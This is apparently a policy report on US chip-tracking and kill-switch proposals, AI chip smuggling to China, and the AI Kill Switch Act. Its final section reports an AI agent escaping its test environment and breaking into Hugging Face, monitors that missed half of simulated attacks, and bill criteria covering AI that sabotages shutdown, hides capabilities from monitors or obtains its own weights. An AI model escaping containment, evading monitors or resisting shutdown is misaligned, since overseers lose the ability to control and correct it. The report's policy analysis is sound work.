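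| Deadline | What the Commerce Department must or may do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days after enactment | Must tell Congress which mechanisms it plans to propose | July 29, 2027 |
| 270 days | Must publish draft rules | September 27, 2027 |
| One year | Must issue final rules and require a mechanism | December 31, 2027 |
| Two years, then yearly for three more | Must report on possible improvements | End of 2028 to end of 2031 |
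| Two years after each study | May make improvements compulsory until then | End of 2030 to end of 2033 |

Four kinds of mechanism would qualify: periodic inspections, periodic statements from a trusted company that it still has all its chips, location checks based on a chip's reply time, and other methods that the department finds convincing. The department could require different mechanisms in different regions or from different companies, so the bill doesn't guarantee that any chip will have a location check.

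A company's statement could work well if it came from a big American cloud provider that runs its own data center in Malaysia, but it would be worthless from a smuggler's shell company, so much depends on which companies the department trusts. Rehman also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, so a dishonest customer could have time to move chips before the inspectors arrive.

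The final rules could require companies to tell BIS, the department's export-control agency, when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip is where it should be or when someone seems to have tampered with it. The department could also keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. Breaking the rules would violate export controls, and US law allows up to 20 years in prison for willful violations.

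### Could it lead to a kill switch?

The June text states that it does not direct the Secretary to require any mechanism that may hinder a chip's "capability or functionality", "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". It also does not direct the Secretary to require physical changes to chips for location checks, or to apply the rules to chips inside the United States.

But declining to require a kill switch does not forbid one. The later studies would have to examine ways to prevent tampering and, at the Secretary's discretion, other ways to prevent "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips. The Secretary could then require suitable improvements for exports. An expiring license that stops a smuggled chip from working would prevent unauthorized use, so a future Secretary might argue that the law allows it. Opponents could answer that Congress named kill switches to exclude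 them, and a court might agree.

The studies would also have to estimate each method's cost, its effect on performance, the new weaknesses it introduces, and the cost of defeating it on a large scale. The last estimate would be especially valuable because few tests have covered attacks.

### The case for requiring checks

Supporters can point out that even Nvidia doesn't know where all its chips go. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. On December 3, 2026, Huang told senators that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026).

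Huang also planned to testify that Nvidia had not knowingly sold chips to any company that diverted them, according to CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). If that is true, it strengthens the case for the bill, because a seller that can't recognize smugglers among its customers needs a way to check on the chips after the sale.

The direct cost is also low. The highest estimate for running the servers that time chips' replies is $12.5 million a year. By Faisal's figures, Nvidia made $2.4 billion in China last quarter from its less advanced chips alone, or $12.5 million about every 11 hours.

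Checks might even help honest customers. The license requirement that the United States introduced in November covers whole countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia, worried about "vilifying an entire region". Rudometkin said the company would gladly use Nvidia's tracking software if that helped its customers get approval. The June text could also help such customers, because the department's report to Congress must include any recommendations for looser export rules on chips with security mechanisms.

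This mix of security and trade appeals to groups with different priorities. The Center for AI Safety's action fund, which lobbies to reduce large-scale risks from AI, supports the bill. So does the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank that wants the United States to keep its lead in technology. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator who often criticizes big companies, wants every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". Companies that sell location technology also support the bill. They would profit if the Commerce Department chose location checks, but probably not if it relied on inspections.

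### The case against

In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, Nvidia's trade body, and other industry groups asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the "burdensome" tracking rules. They wanted a full review of technical feasibility and standards first. In March 2026 the association called the rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

It is fair to call timed location checks on a large fleet "new" and "untested." Calling them "infeasible" is harder to defend if, as Foster says, Nvidia privately agreed that it could do them. But Foster is a sponsor of the bill and wants it to pass, and Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that he told MIT Technology Review in November that the company never put this in writing. Nvidia might also be able to write the software without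 knowing whether it would catch smugglers.

Some critics thought 180 days was far too short, because major changes to a chip's design take two to three years. That objection is much weaker now because the deadline is longer, the June text does not direct the Secretary to require new hardware for location checks, and a firmware rollout could take as little as six months, according to one estimate cited by Transformer.

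The security objection is stronger. Any compulsory software on a chip may give attackers another way in, and a government record of where every exported AI chip is and who uses it would be a valuable target for spies. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy is among the bill's opponents. The June text requires the Secretary to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity when considering later improvements. That is sensible, but it doesn't settle who would hold the record or how they would protect it.

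Opponents also fear losing customers. If foreign governments believe that American chips report to Washington, they may prefer Huawei's. Transformer noted in 2025 that Chinese chips were still far behind in quality and scale, so most buyers probably couldn't switch soon. They might switch later, though, much as Norway's bus operator tightened its purchasing rules after testing its Chinese buses. The June text would let the Secretary waive requirements that unduly burdened US competitiveness, but only after finding that they also conflicted with national security and that other export powers were insufficient.

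Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Transformer in 2025 that location checks make sense only while the US government wants to limit China's access to chips, and that this goal might not last much longer. US policy then loosened in January 2026 and tightened again in November. If Congress also passes the AI Overwatch Act, at least the ban on Blackwell sales will have a fixed minimum term.

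### Is a phone lock a fair comparison?

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, made the company's argument about user control in an August 2025 blog post. He was answering people who had suggested phone-finding and remote-wiping tools as models for a switch on AI chips. He argued that, unlike those tools, a kill switch built into a chip would be a permanent flaw that the user couldn't remove. He compared it to buying a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

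This is a good argument against a switch that Nvidia or a government could trigger at any time. Some car dealers keep such a control, and the Texas break-in showed the danger of it. A flaw in a chip's circuits would also be harder to fix than one in an app, as Volkswagen found with the weak chips in its keys.

But the argument leaves out that phone locks work partly because the owner can turn them off and a thief can't, and because California required phone makers to include them.

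The owner of a smuggled chip is often a shell company that bought it openly as part of the smuggling operation, so an optional control would be useless against the people it is meant to stop. Nvidia is right that this makes a chip control very different from a phone lock, but that doesn't show that every compulsory control is unsafe.

Another response is that Nvidia was arguing against something the bill doesn't require. Transformer points out that timing a chip's replies needs neither a kill switch nor a backdoor. Nvidia now distinguishes reporting from disabling, describing its monitoring software as read-only. Its August argument is therefore much stronger against expiring licenses or remote disablement than against the Chip Security Act.

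### China's summons of Nvidia

Nvidia was also trying to reassure China. On July 31, 2025, the country's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking features and American experts' claims that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. It published no evidence of backdoors, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any.

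The episode supports the company's warning about lost trust, since a proposal in Congress was enough to bring Nvidia's existing products under suspicion. But China also had a commercial reason to discourage purchases, because it was building up its own chip industry and reportedly planned to triple its output of AI chips the following year. It is hard to tell how much the regulator feared a backdoor.

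If Foster's account is accurate, the summons might explain why Nvidia would say in private, but not in public, that tracking is feasible. A public admission would have seemed to confirm the regulator's suspicions. By late 2026 Nvidia had less to lose in China. It had stopped selling licensed H200 chips there and told investors not to expect any revenue from the country, although it was still selling less advanced chips.

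Beijing has kept up its opposition. In July 2026, when US lawmakers moved to add the three chip measures to the defense bill, China's government called the curbs a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

### The Clipper chip

Nvidia's August 2025 post also used the Clipper chip as a warning. The Clinton administration introduced the chip in 1993 to encrypt phone calls. The National Security Agency had designed it so that police could still listen with legal permission. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies each held half. During a call, the chip sent a block of data that police could use to identify the key they needed.

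In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a weakness in this arrangement. The receiving chip checked the block of data with a 16-bit code, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could generate random fakes until one passed and then make an encrypted call that police couldn't unlock. Few private customers bought the chip anyway, and the government had abandoned it by 1996.

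Nvidia cited Clipper to show that built-in access creates openings for malicious outsiders. But the flaw Blaze found let the phone's holder escape government control, rather than letting a stranger listen to calls. For AI chips, this suggests that the people a control is meant to restrain may find its weak points first. Clipper's cipher was also secret, so outside experts couldn't test it properly before the government adopted it. Carmakers later repeated this mistake with their keys.

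The comparison is weaker in other ways. Clipper gave police access to private conversations, whereas a location check reveals nothing about what a chip is computing. Private customers could also buy a different encryption device, while buyers of the most advanced AI chips have few alternatives. Clipper is more relevant to Nvidia's fears about foreign sales, because companies abroad had little reason to trust a chip whose keys the US government held.

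### How the politics differ from the phone case

California's phone bill at first failed in the state senate, while the chip bill passed its House committee with no votes against. One likely reason is that the chip bill leaves the Commerce Department to make the hardest decision, which is what kind of check to require. Another is that it applies only to AI chips abroad, whereas California's law affected every new smartphone sold in the state. Most people who would have to prove where their chips are can't vote in US elections.

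The phone dispute was largely about whether the lock should be on by default and who could trigger it, while the chip dispute has been about whether checks are feasible and whether foreign customers would accept them. Both industries warned about hackers and preferred voluntary measures.

Phone makers paid for the locks, but their customers benefited, so Apple had a reason to offer one long before any law required it. A buyer of AI chips gains little from proving where the chips are, except perhaps an easier export license. The software would cost Nvidia little, but the company would run a much larger risk of losing sales. Market demand was therefore unlikely to produce a compulsory location check.

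Nvidia acted before the law required it to, but under pressure. Its monitoring software was optional at first. By early November 2026, Nvidia was reportedly requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to join a monitoring program if they wanted official partner status (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). Later that month, the company faced a scandal over Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company. Martin reported that US authorities are investigating Megaspeed for smuggling chips to China. Nvidia announced its broader requirement for foreign neoclouds three days before Huang appeared in the Senate.

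The timing resembles that of CTIA, the wireless trade body, which promised phone locks while California's bill was pending. Nvidia has also said it will keep checking customers' sites after delivery. Its software and site visits resemble two of the mechanisms in the June text, so the law might change little for its customers if the Commerce Department accepts these measures. But the law would also cover AMD and other chip designers that have made no such promise. Phone laws seem to have hurried Samsung and Microsoft more than Apple, and a chip law might likewise affect Nvidia's competitors more than Nvidia.

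## Which conditions carry over to keeping AI chips out of unauthorized hands?

In some ways AI chips are easier to lock than phones or cars. A few companies design most of them, and new chips make up a large share of the total within a year. But buyers of smuggled chips want to run them, sometimes have state backing, and may pay several times the US price. A location check could expose large smuggling schemes sooner. To make smuggling unprofitable, a lock would have to be much harder to defeat than the ones on phones.

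### How the chips reach China

In a typical scheme, a front company buys servers that each hold several AI chips and ships them to Southeast Asia under a false buyer's name. A broker then sends them on to China. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at CSET, told Tavenner that this is easy for two reasons. Factories outside the United States make most of the chips, so US agents have few chances to intercept them. A chip may also pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller on its way to the user, and each sale gives smugglers an opportunity.

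Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, compares four US cases in which prosecutors have charged eleven people since November 2025.

| Case | Alleged method | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | Sold servers to a company in Southeast Asia, which sent some on to China | $2.5 billion sold; $510 million traced to China |
| Earthmade Computer | Shipped servers from Los Angeles through Malaysia | $300 million |
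| Hao Global | Used a Texas shell company and labeled chips as "adapter modules" | $160 million, including attempts |
| Janford Realtor | Used a Florida company with a real estate name and shipped through Malaysia and Thailand | $3.89 million in payments; 400 A100 chips |

Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself. The contractor Willy Sun, one of the three defendants in that case, pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw has pleaded not guilty. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) also describes a Taiwanese case in which prosecutors allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's advanced B300 chips reached China.

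Prosecutors allege that nonworking replicas also appeared at an August 2025 inspection in which Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers. A location check would probably have exposed the trick.

It might also have helped with Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation, which imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. Huang could not or would not tell senators how many chips had gone to Megaspeed.

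Trade records show very little of this. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) searched them for restricted Nvidia chips going to China or Hong Kong through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, and found 50 shipments from 2023 to 2025, worth about $13.4 million. At roughly $30,000 per chip, that is about 450 chips.

### The estimate of more than 450,000 chips

The figure of over 450,000 smuggled chips that Tavenner cites probably comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026), in which the research group Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took 466,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025, with a 90% range of 211,000 to 1.09 million. Many were newer than the H100, so together they had the computing power of about 660,000 H100s.

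Epoch AI combined two estimates. The diversion estimate starts with indictments and news investigations, which allege the diversion of about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s. Epoch AI reduced this total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never arrived. It then scaled up the result, assuming that investigators and journalists had detected about a quarter of all smuggling.

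The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells, then adds some chips for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. For 2024, the assumed ranges were 38 to 150 sellers and roughly 200 to 12,000 chips per seller. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents.

Their rough agreement is reassuring, but the detection rate is little more than an educated guess. Epoch AI based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Suppose chips equivalent to 150,000 H100s actually reached China in the known cases. The total would be 300,000 if those cases were half of all smuggling, 600,000 if they were a quarter, and 1.5 million if they were a tenth.

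The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for 89% of the computing power allegedly diverted. Megaspeed's missing chips may not all be in China.

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gave an earlier median estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, compared with Epoch AI's 169,000. This gives Epoch AI's figure only limited support, because Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS.

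Smuggled chips make up about 3% of global AI computing power and roughly a third of China's, based on Epoch AI's median estimate. Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is defensible relative to the world's supply, but the share of China's computing power matters more for a policy meant to limit China.

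### Few makers and large sites

Phone locks spread quickly because a few companies make most phones. The AI chip market is similarly concentrated. If Nvidia and AMD built in a control, their chips would have it before reaching any distributor or shell company. The US can regulate both companies, but not Chinese chipmakers.

The size of AI data centers also makes unauthorized use easier to detect. A thief can hide a phone in a foil-lined bag, but thousands of AI chips need a building, a large power supply and many workers. Quartz reported that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips at some three dozen sites. Journalists and researchers learned of those plans without tracking devices in the chips.

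But finding a data center in China does not let US officials seize its chips. Selling US-restricted chips isn't even illegal in China, according to Epoch AI. Exposure can still deter some buyers. Many Chinese technology companies avoid holding Nvidia hardware on their own books because they fear US sanctions, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidias B300 server at US1 million in China*.

Small installations are easier to hide. One seller in China said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. With eight chips per server, that is at most 38 servers, which could fit in an ordinary server room. Frontier training needs far larger clusters, so size helps enforcement most against the largest users.

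### Updates and support

A thief who erases a stolen iPhone needs Apple's server to set it up again. Nvidia has a weaker version of this power because its customers rely on it for repairs, software and advice. The company said it provides no service or support for diverted systems, according to Invezz's *Nvidia B300 server prices in China surge amid supply crunch* (2026).

Black-market prices suggest that buyers can manage without official support, or at least expect to. Smuggled servers sold for far more than the US price after Nvidia gave that warning. Some buyers may later find that their servers are unreliable, but that risk has not kept prices down.

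Firmware updates are also a poor way to lock chips that are already in China, because the holder can refuse them and the chips will usually keep working. Dependence on Nvidia would constrain the holder only if the chip needed something new from the company to keep running, such as a renewal for an expiring license.

### How fast new chips would replace old ones

Immobilizers took decades to reach nearly every car. Shutdown controls built into new AI chips would spread much faster, because each year's sales add much more computing power than the previous year's. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the computing power sold is growing 2.5-fold a year.

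Call the latest year's sales 1. The year before, sales were 1/2.5, and the year before that 1/2.5². If growth was steady and no chips have been retired, all sales up to now add up to

1 + 1/2.5 + 1/2.5² + … = 1 / (1 − 1/2.5) = 1.67.

The latest year's chips therefore make up 1 / 1.67 = 1 − 1/2.5 = 60% of all capacity sold. The table compares this with the figure for cars that last 14.5 years, assuming that every new chip or car has the lock.

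| Years since the lock became standard | Cars with the lock | AI computing capacity with the lock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 60% |
| 2 | 14% | 84% |
| 3 | 21% | 94% |

Even if growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, a third of capacity would have the lock after one year. Retiring old chips would raise that share.

These percentages measure how quickly unprotected chips become a small share of the total, not how quickly they disappear. If smugglers have already taken the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China, a lock on new chips would leave all of them running. Buyers who know a lock is coming can also stock up beforehand.

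### Holders who want to use the chip

Most phone thieves want money and joyriders usually want an easy car, so a lock that makes the job harder can lead both to give up. Smugglers also want money, so a lock that lowered the price of smuggled chips could deter smuggling. But the final buyer wants the computing power and may pay someone to defeat the lock.

Some of those buyers have links to the state. Kondi found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, and that most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry. Banned B300 chips have also turned up in the network of state-owned China Telecom. These organizations could plausibly get help from a government laboratory. Car immobilizers were likewise least effective against the professionals who stole expensive cars.

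A lawful owner has little reason to help either, because proving where the chips are brings no direct benefit. CNAS suggests making such proof a condition for importing chips, which would give honest buyers a reason to cooperate. It also recommends rewards for people who report violations. Both ideas are meant to create the kind of self-interest that phone owners had in using locks from the start.

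### Data centers that don't connect

Unlike an immobilizer, a location check needs an outside connection, which a smuggler has good reason to block. Even if the smuggler blocks it, the chips can still exchange data with each other inside the building.

A chip's failure to reply is still a useful lead if officials know which chips should reply. Following it up can't recover the missing chips, but Feldgoise describes a more modest goal for enforcement, disrupting big smuggling rings to reduce future diversion. The government has few resources for finding these rings in other ways. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made $140 million from just three reported deals, while BIS's annual budget for enforcing export controls was $55 million.

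Checks would have to be frequent. The $510 million of Super Micro servers that prosecutors traced to China arrived there between April and May 2025, so a check every three months might not have found a problem until all the servers were gone. Sellers would also have to act on the results, unlike those who kept supplying Megaspeed.

### When smuggling a server pays

The break-even rule for stolen phones applies to smuggled servers too. Smuggling breaks even when q = (C − P) / (W − P), where q is the share of smuggled servers that work in China despite the lock, C is the cost of buying and smuggling a server, W is the price of a working server, and P is the value of a locked one.

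A B300 server costs about $550,000 in the United States, according to The Next Web (2026). In China, its price rose from about 4 million yuan (roughly $570,000) in late 2025 to about $1 million in April 2026. By October, sellers in Shenzhen were asking more than 17 million yuan (about $2.5 million), according to 华尔街见闻's *倒卖B300*. In November, offers reached $3.4 million, according to Ferreira's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (2026).

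The late-2025 price was barely above the US price, so unless smugglers bought at a discount, getting a server into China must have cost very little then. Smuggling has probably cost more since the arrests, so the table uses an assumed cost of $150,000, which makes C $700,000. It also uses an assumed value of $100,000 for a locked server sold for parts.

The last column shows the case where smugglers have to defeat the lock on each chip separately, at $100,000 a chip. With eight chips in a server, that raises C to $1.5 million.

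| Price of a working server in China | Break-even q if one method opens every chip | Break-even q if each chip needs its own attack |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (April 2026) | 67% | Unprofitable even at 100% |
| $2.5 million (October 2026) | 25% | 58% |
| $3.4 million (highest offer, November 2026) | 18% | 42% |

At October's price, smugglers could fail to open three-quarters of their servers and still break even. Giving every chip its own key would have stopped the trade at April's price, but not at October's.

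A single method that unlocked every chip would be very profitable. Suppose it cost $100 million to develop and almost nothing to repeat. At October's price, the profit on each server is $1.8 million, so 56 servers would cover the development cost. At April's price, it would take 334 servers, or fewer than 2,700 chips.

Enforcement can also raise prices. Hardly anyone pays more for a stolen phone than for a new one, which limits what thieves can earn. Chinese buyers can't legally import a B300 server, so its price has no such limit. A lock that kept some servers out of China would make those that still got in scarcer and more expensive, which would partly offset the lock's effect on smugglers' profits.

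Smugglers may get less than the highest prices suggest, because those prices are offers, not completed sales. 华尔街见闻 describes a broker who spent almost two months looking for B300 servers without completing a deal, in a market full of middlemen and fraud. Middlemen also take a share of what the buyer pays.

The Chip Security Act, if it passes, would not directly change q, because a location check leaves the chip running. It can only raise C. Suppose setting up a front company that suppliers trust with large orders costs $20 million. If officials expose the company after it has diverted 100 servers, that adds $200,000 to the cost of each. If they expose it after ten, it adds $2 million, more than the whole margin at October's price. How quickly officials expose the company therefore matters a great deal. A smuggler with many small, cheap fronts would lose less each time one was exposed.

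### Where the demand would go

Some car thieves turned to older cars when new ones got immobilizers. Buyers of AI chips also have alternatives, including older chips, Chinese chips and rented computing abroad.

Buyers have already begun moving to older chips. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* reported in June 2026 that servers with the five-year-old A100 had roughly tripled in price since late 2025, to as much as $82,000, and that companies were modifying gaming cards for AI work. In December, Shenzhen resellers said that B300 servers had sold out, so buyers who needed chips immediately had to settle for the H200, H100 or A100, according to *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026).

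At June's prices, A100s cost less than B300s for the same computing power, which makes older chips attractive to anyone who can find enough of them. By the conversions that Epoch AI uses, each H100-equivalent cost about $33,000 with A100s and $54,000 with B300s, assuming that both kinds of server hold eight chips and that a B300 matches a B200. But a buyer needs about eight A100s to match one B200, along with more space and electricity.

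Some older chips can even be exported to China legally. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Together they have nearly as much computing power as Epoch AI's median estimate of what was smuggled over two years. If Beijing let them in, demand for smuggled chips would probably fall, whatever the United States did about chip locks.

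**Chinese chips** are the alternative that US officials can do least about. CNAS found that only two of 22 notable models developed exclusively in China by 2025 had been trained on Chinese chips, so they were a weak substitute then. But Semafor reported in April 2026 that big Chinese companies were scrambling for Huawei chips after a new AI model suggested that they could perform very well. 方 reported in December that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had begun moving their 2027 hardware budgets toward Chinese chips.

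A lock on American chips would probably encourage China to develop its own, but it is unlikely to be the main cause. Export limits and Beijing's own policy already encourage this, and the Institute for Security and Technology observed that even allowing H200 sales did not seem to change China's effort.

**Renting computing power** abroad requires no smuggling, and the chips pass every location check because they are where their owner says they are. Epoch AI's estimate leaves out such rentals, which US rules generally allowed at the time. The November rule now bars Chinese customers from renting large quantities of chips they are forbidden to buy.

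Early price changes suggest the rule had some effect. The price of renting B300s in China rose by almost 10% after mid-November, according to 方, while the US price fell by about 7% from October, to $7.19 an hour. A worldwide shortage would have raised both prices. It is too early to know whether Chinese companies have found other routes, such as renting through intermediaries.

Another gap is that export controls don't stop companies from selling AI chips to Chinese-owned firms in the United States, the Council on Foreign Relations notes. Some of those firms have leased or sold chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), which cites a CBS News investigation. Finding such arrangements requires records of owners and customers as well as chip locations.

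Displacement would therefore reduce the benefit of a chip lock but might not cancel it. Buyers who switch to A100s or Chinese chips may get less computing power or wait longer for it. Renting could give buyers access to the same chips as smuggling, so the effect of a lock depends heavily on how well officials enforce the rental rule.

### The conditions compared

| Condition that helps a lock | For AI chips | Reason |
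|---|---|---|
| A few makers can install it everywhere | Holds | Nvidia and AMD could cover most advanced chips outside China's own industry |
| New devices quickly outnumber old ones | Holds | One year's sales are about 60% of all capacity sold, though old chips keep working |
| The device is hard to hide | Partly holds | Large clusters attract attention, but small ones don't, and US officials can't seize chips in China |
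| The holder depends on the maker | Partly holds | Chips run without official support unless they need a renewable license |
| The lock works without a connection | Partly holds | An expiring license could, but a location check only reveals that a chip is silent |
| Opening one device doesn't open the rest | Partly holds | Separate keys help, but one firmware flaw could affect every chip |
| Buyers lack good alternatives | Partly holds | Older and Chinese chips are weaker or scarce, but rented chips can be just as good |
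| The holder has limited skill and money | Fails | Some buyers have a state's resources |
| The lawful holder benefits from the lock | Fails | Owners gain little unless cooperation helps them get export licenses |
| The trade stops paying if the lock usually works | Fails | At October 2026 prices, smugglers could break even with a quarter of their servers working |

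## Could a chip-level switch stop an AI system in an emergency?

A chip-level switch could help stop a dangerous AI system, but the designs proposed so far would probably take days to work and would not reach older chips. A company that wants to stop its own system can usually do so faster with ordinary software. Chip controls would be most useful if the operator refused to cooperate, if someone had copied the model to other machines, or if several countries had agreed to stop and each wanted proof that the others had stopped.

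### Why an emergency is a harder test than theft

An emergency switch has to stop nearly every chip, so an average like the 40% fall in Dutch car theft is little help in judging whether one would work. Suppose one copy of the dangerous system needs 16 chips. If a shutdown order stopped 40% of the chips in a 100,000-chip data center, the rest could run 3,750 copies. Even if it stopped 99.9%, the remaining 100 chips could run six copies, and one might be enough to prolong the emergency if the system can spread to other computers.

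A chip-level switch is less likely to stop an AI system completely if the system runs in several places. If it runs in ten data centers and each shutdown independently has a 95% chance of working, the chance that all ten work is about 60% (0.95¹⁰).

Speed also matters more for an AI chip than for a phone. A phone lock can take effect days after a theft and still make the phone hard to sell, but a dangerous AI system may do harm until it stops. Its operator may also be a large company that disputes a shutdown order, or a government that ignores it.

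Locking a phone by mistake inconveniences one owner, but shutting down a data center's chips to stop a dangerous AI system could also stop software for hospitals and power companies. AI chips do the same kind of arithmetic for all of these, so a chip-level switch can't easily shut down only the dangerous system.

Nobody will use a switch until someone notices the danger. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran its automated monitoring ten times against 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight attacks every time, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

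In July 2026 an agent built on OpenAI's models escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI now requires staff to pause a flagged agent unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. The rule is fail-closed, meaning that staff must pause the agent if they are unsure. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

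### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. At a recent rental price of $7.19 an hour for a B300 chip, $100 million would rent 10,000 chips for 58 days.

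The duties apply to a company that runs such a system, offers it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Personal, academic and other noncommercial use is exempt. The Department of Homeland Security would have to revise these definitions within 90 days of enactment and then every year.

A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. It would not have to adopt such a graduated response, although the sponsors' press release says the bill would "authorize and establish" one. Any emergency order would still have to be proportionate.

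The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any one of these would qualify:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction
- the system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
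- the system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights (the numbers that make up a model)

The last two do not require any damage, so the government could sometimes act before a disaster. But the Secretary could not act on a prediction alone, and none of the four applies to "red-teaming or other structured testing".

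| Step | Time limit in the bill |
|---|---|
| The company reports an incident | 15 days after learning of it |
| The company preserves the model and its records, notifies users and confirms that it has obeyed an order | As soon as practicable |
| The company asks the Secretary to reconsider | 48 hours after the order |
| The Secretary answers | Five days after the request; silence counts as a refusal |
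| The company asks a federal appeals court to review the order | 60 days after the order |

Asking the Secretary to reconsider would not suspend the order. This makes sense in an emergency, but the order has no expiry date, so a mistaken order could last until the Secretary or a court ended it.

Penalties reach $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and $20 million a day for breaking the emergency provisions. A company that earns the minimum $500 million a year from its system makes about $1.4 million a day, so the higher penalty would be ruinous. A company that earns $50 billion a year makes about $137 million a day and might choose to pay, although the government could also ask a court to enforce the order. The bill forgives technical defects that a company fixes within 30 days of discovering them, which is lenient if the defect is a shutdown mechanism that failed in an emergency.

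The bill sets no requirements for chips or chipmakers. It uses the word "hardware" only in its definition of an AI system. A cloud company would have duties if it earned enough by offering a covered model, but not merely for renting out the chips that run one.

### Criticisms and prospects

The bill might not have applied to either of the incidents its sponsors cite. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the first, the Hugging Face break-in, began during a test with a model OpenAI had not released. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a "controlled environment", which the agent had left. The other incident, described below, began with a way around a model's safeguards. Nobody reported deaths, major damage or a system escaping control, so it probably wouldn't have met the bill's definition either.

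DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) notes that the bill depends on companies' cooperation and that future models might learn to bypass a switch. Bill Gates objects that AI systems cannot yet "autonomously grab computers" and resist shutdown, and he prefers compulsory monitoring (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Monitoring would help with the detection problem, but stopping a system after an alarm would still require a separate mechanism.

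*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) criticizes proposals for AI kill switches for leaving it unclear who would use them, when, and what they would shut off. H.R. 9917 is fairly clear about who would use a kill switch but vaguer about when, because an AI agent that takes an unwanted shortcut could arguably count as pursuing an unintended goal.

TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that ordered shutdowns could also interrupt work at businesses that rely on AI.

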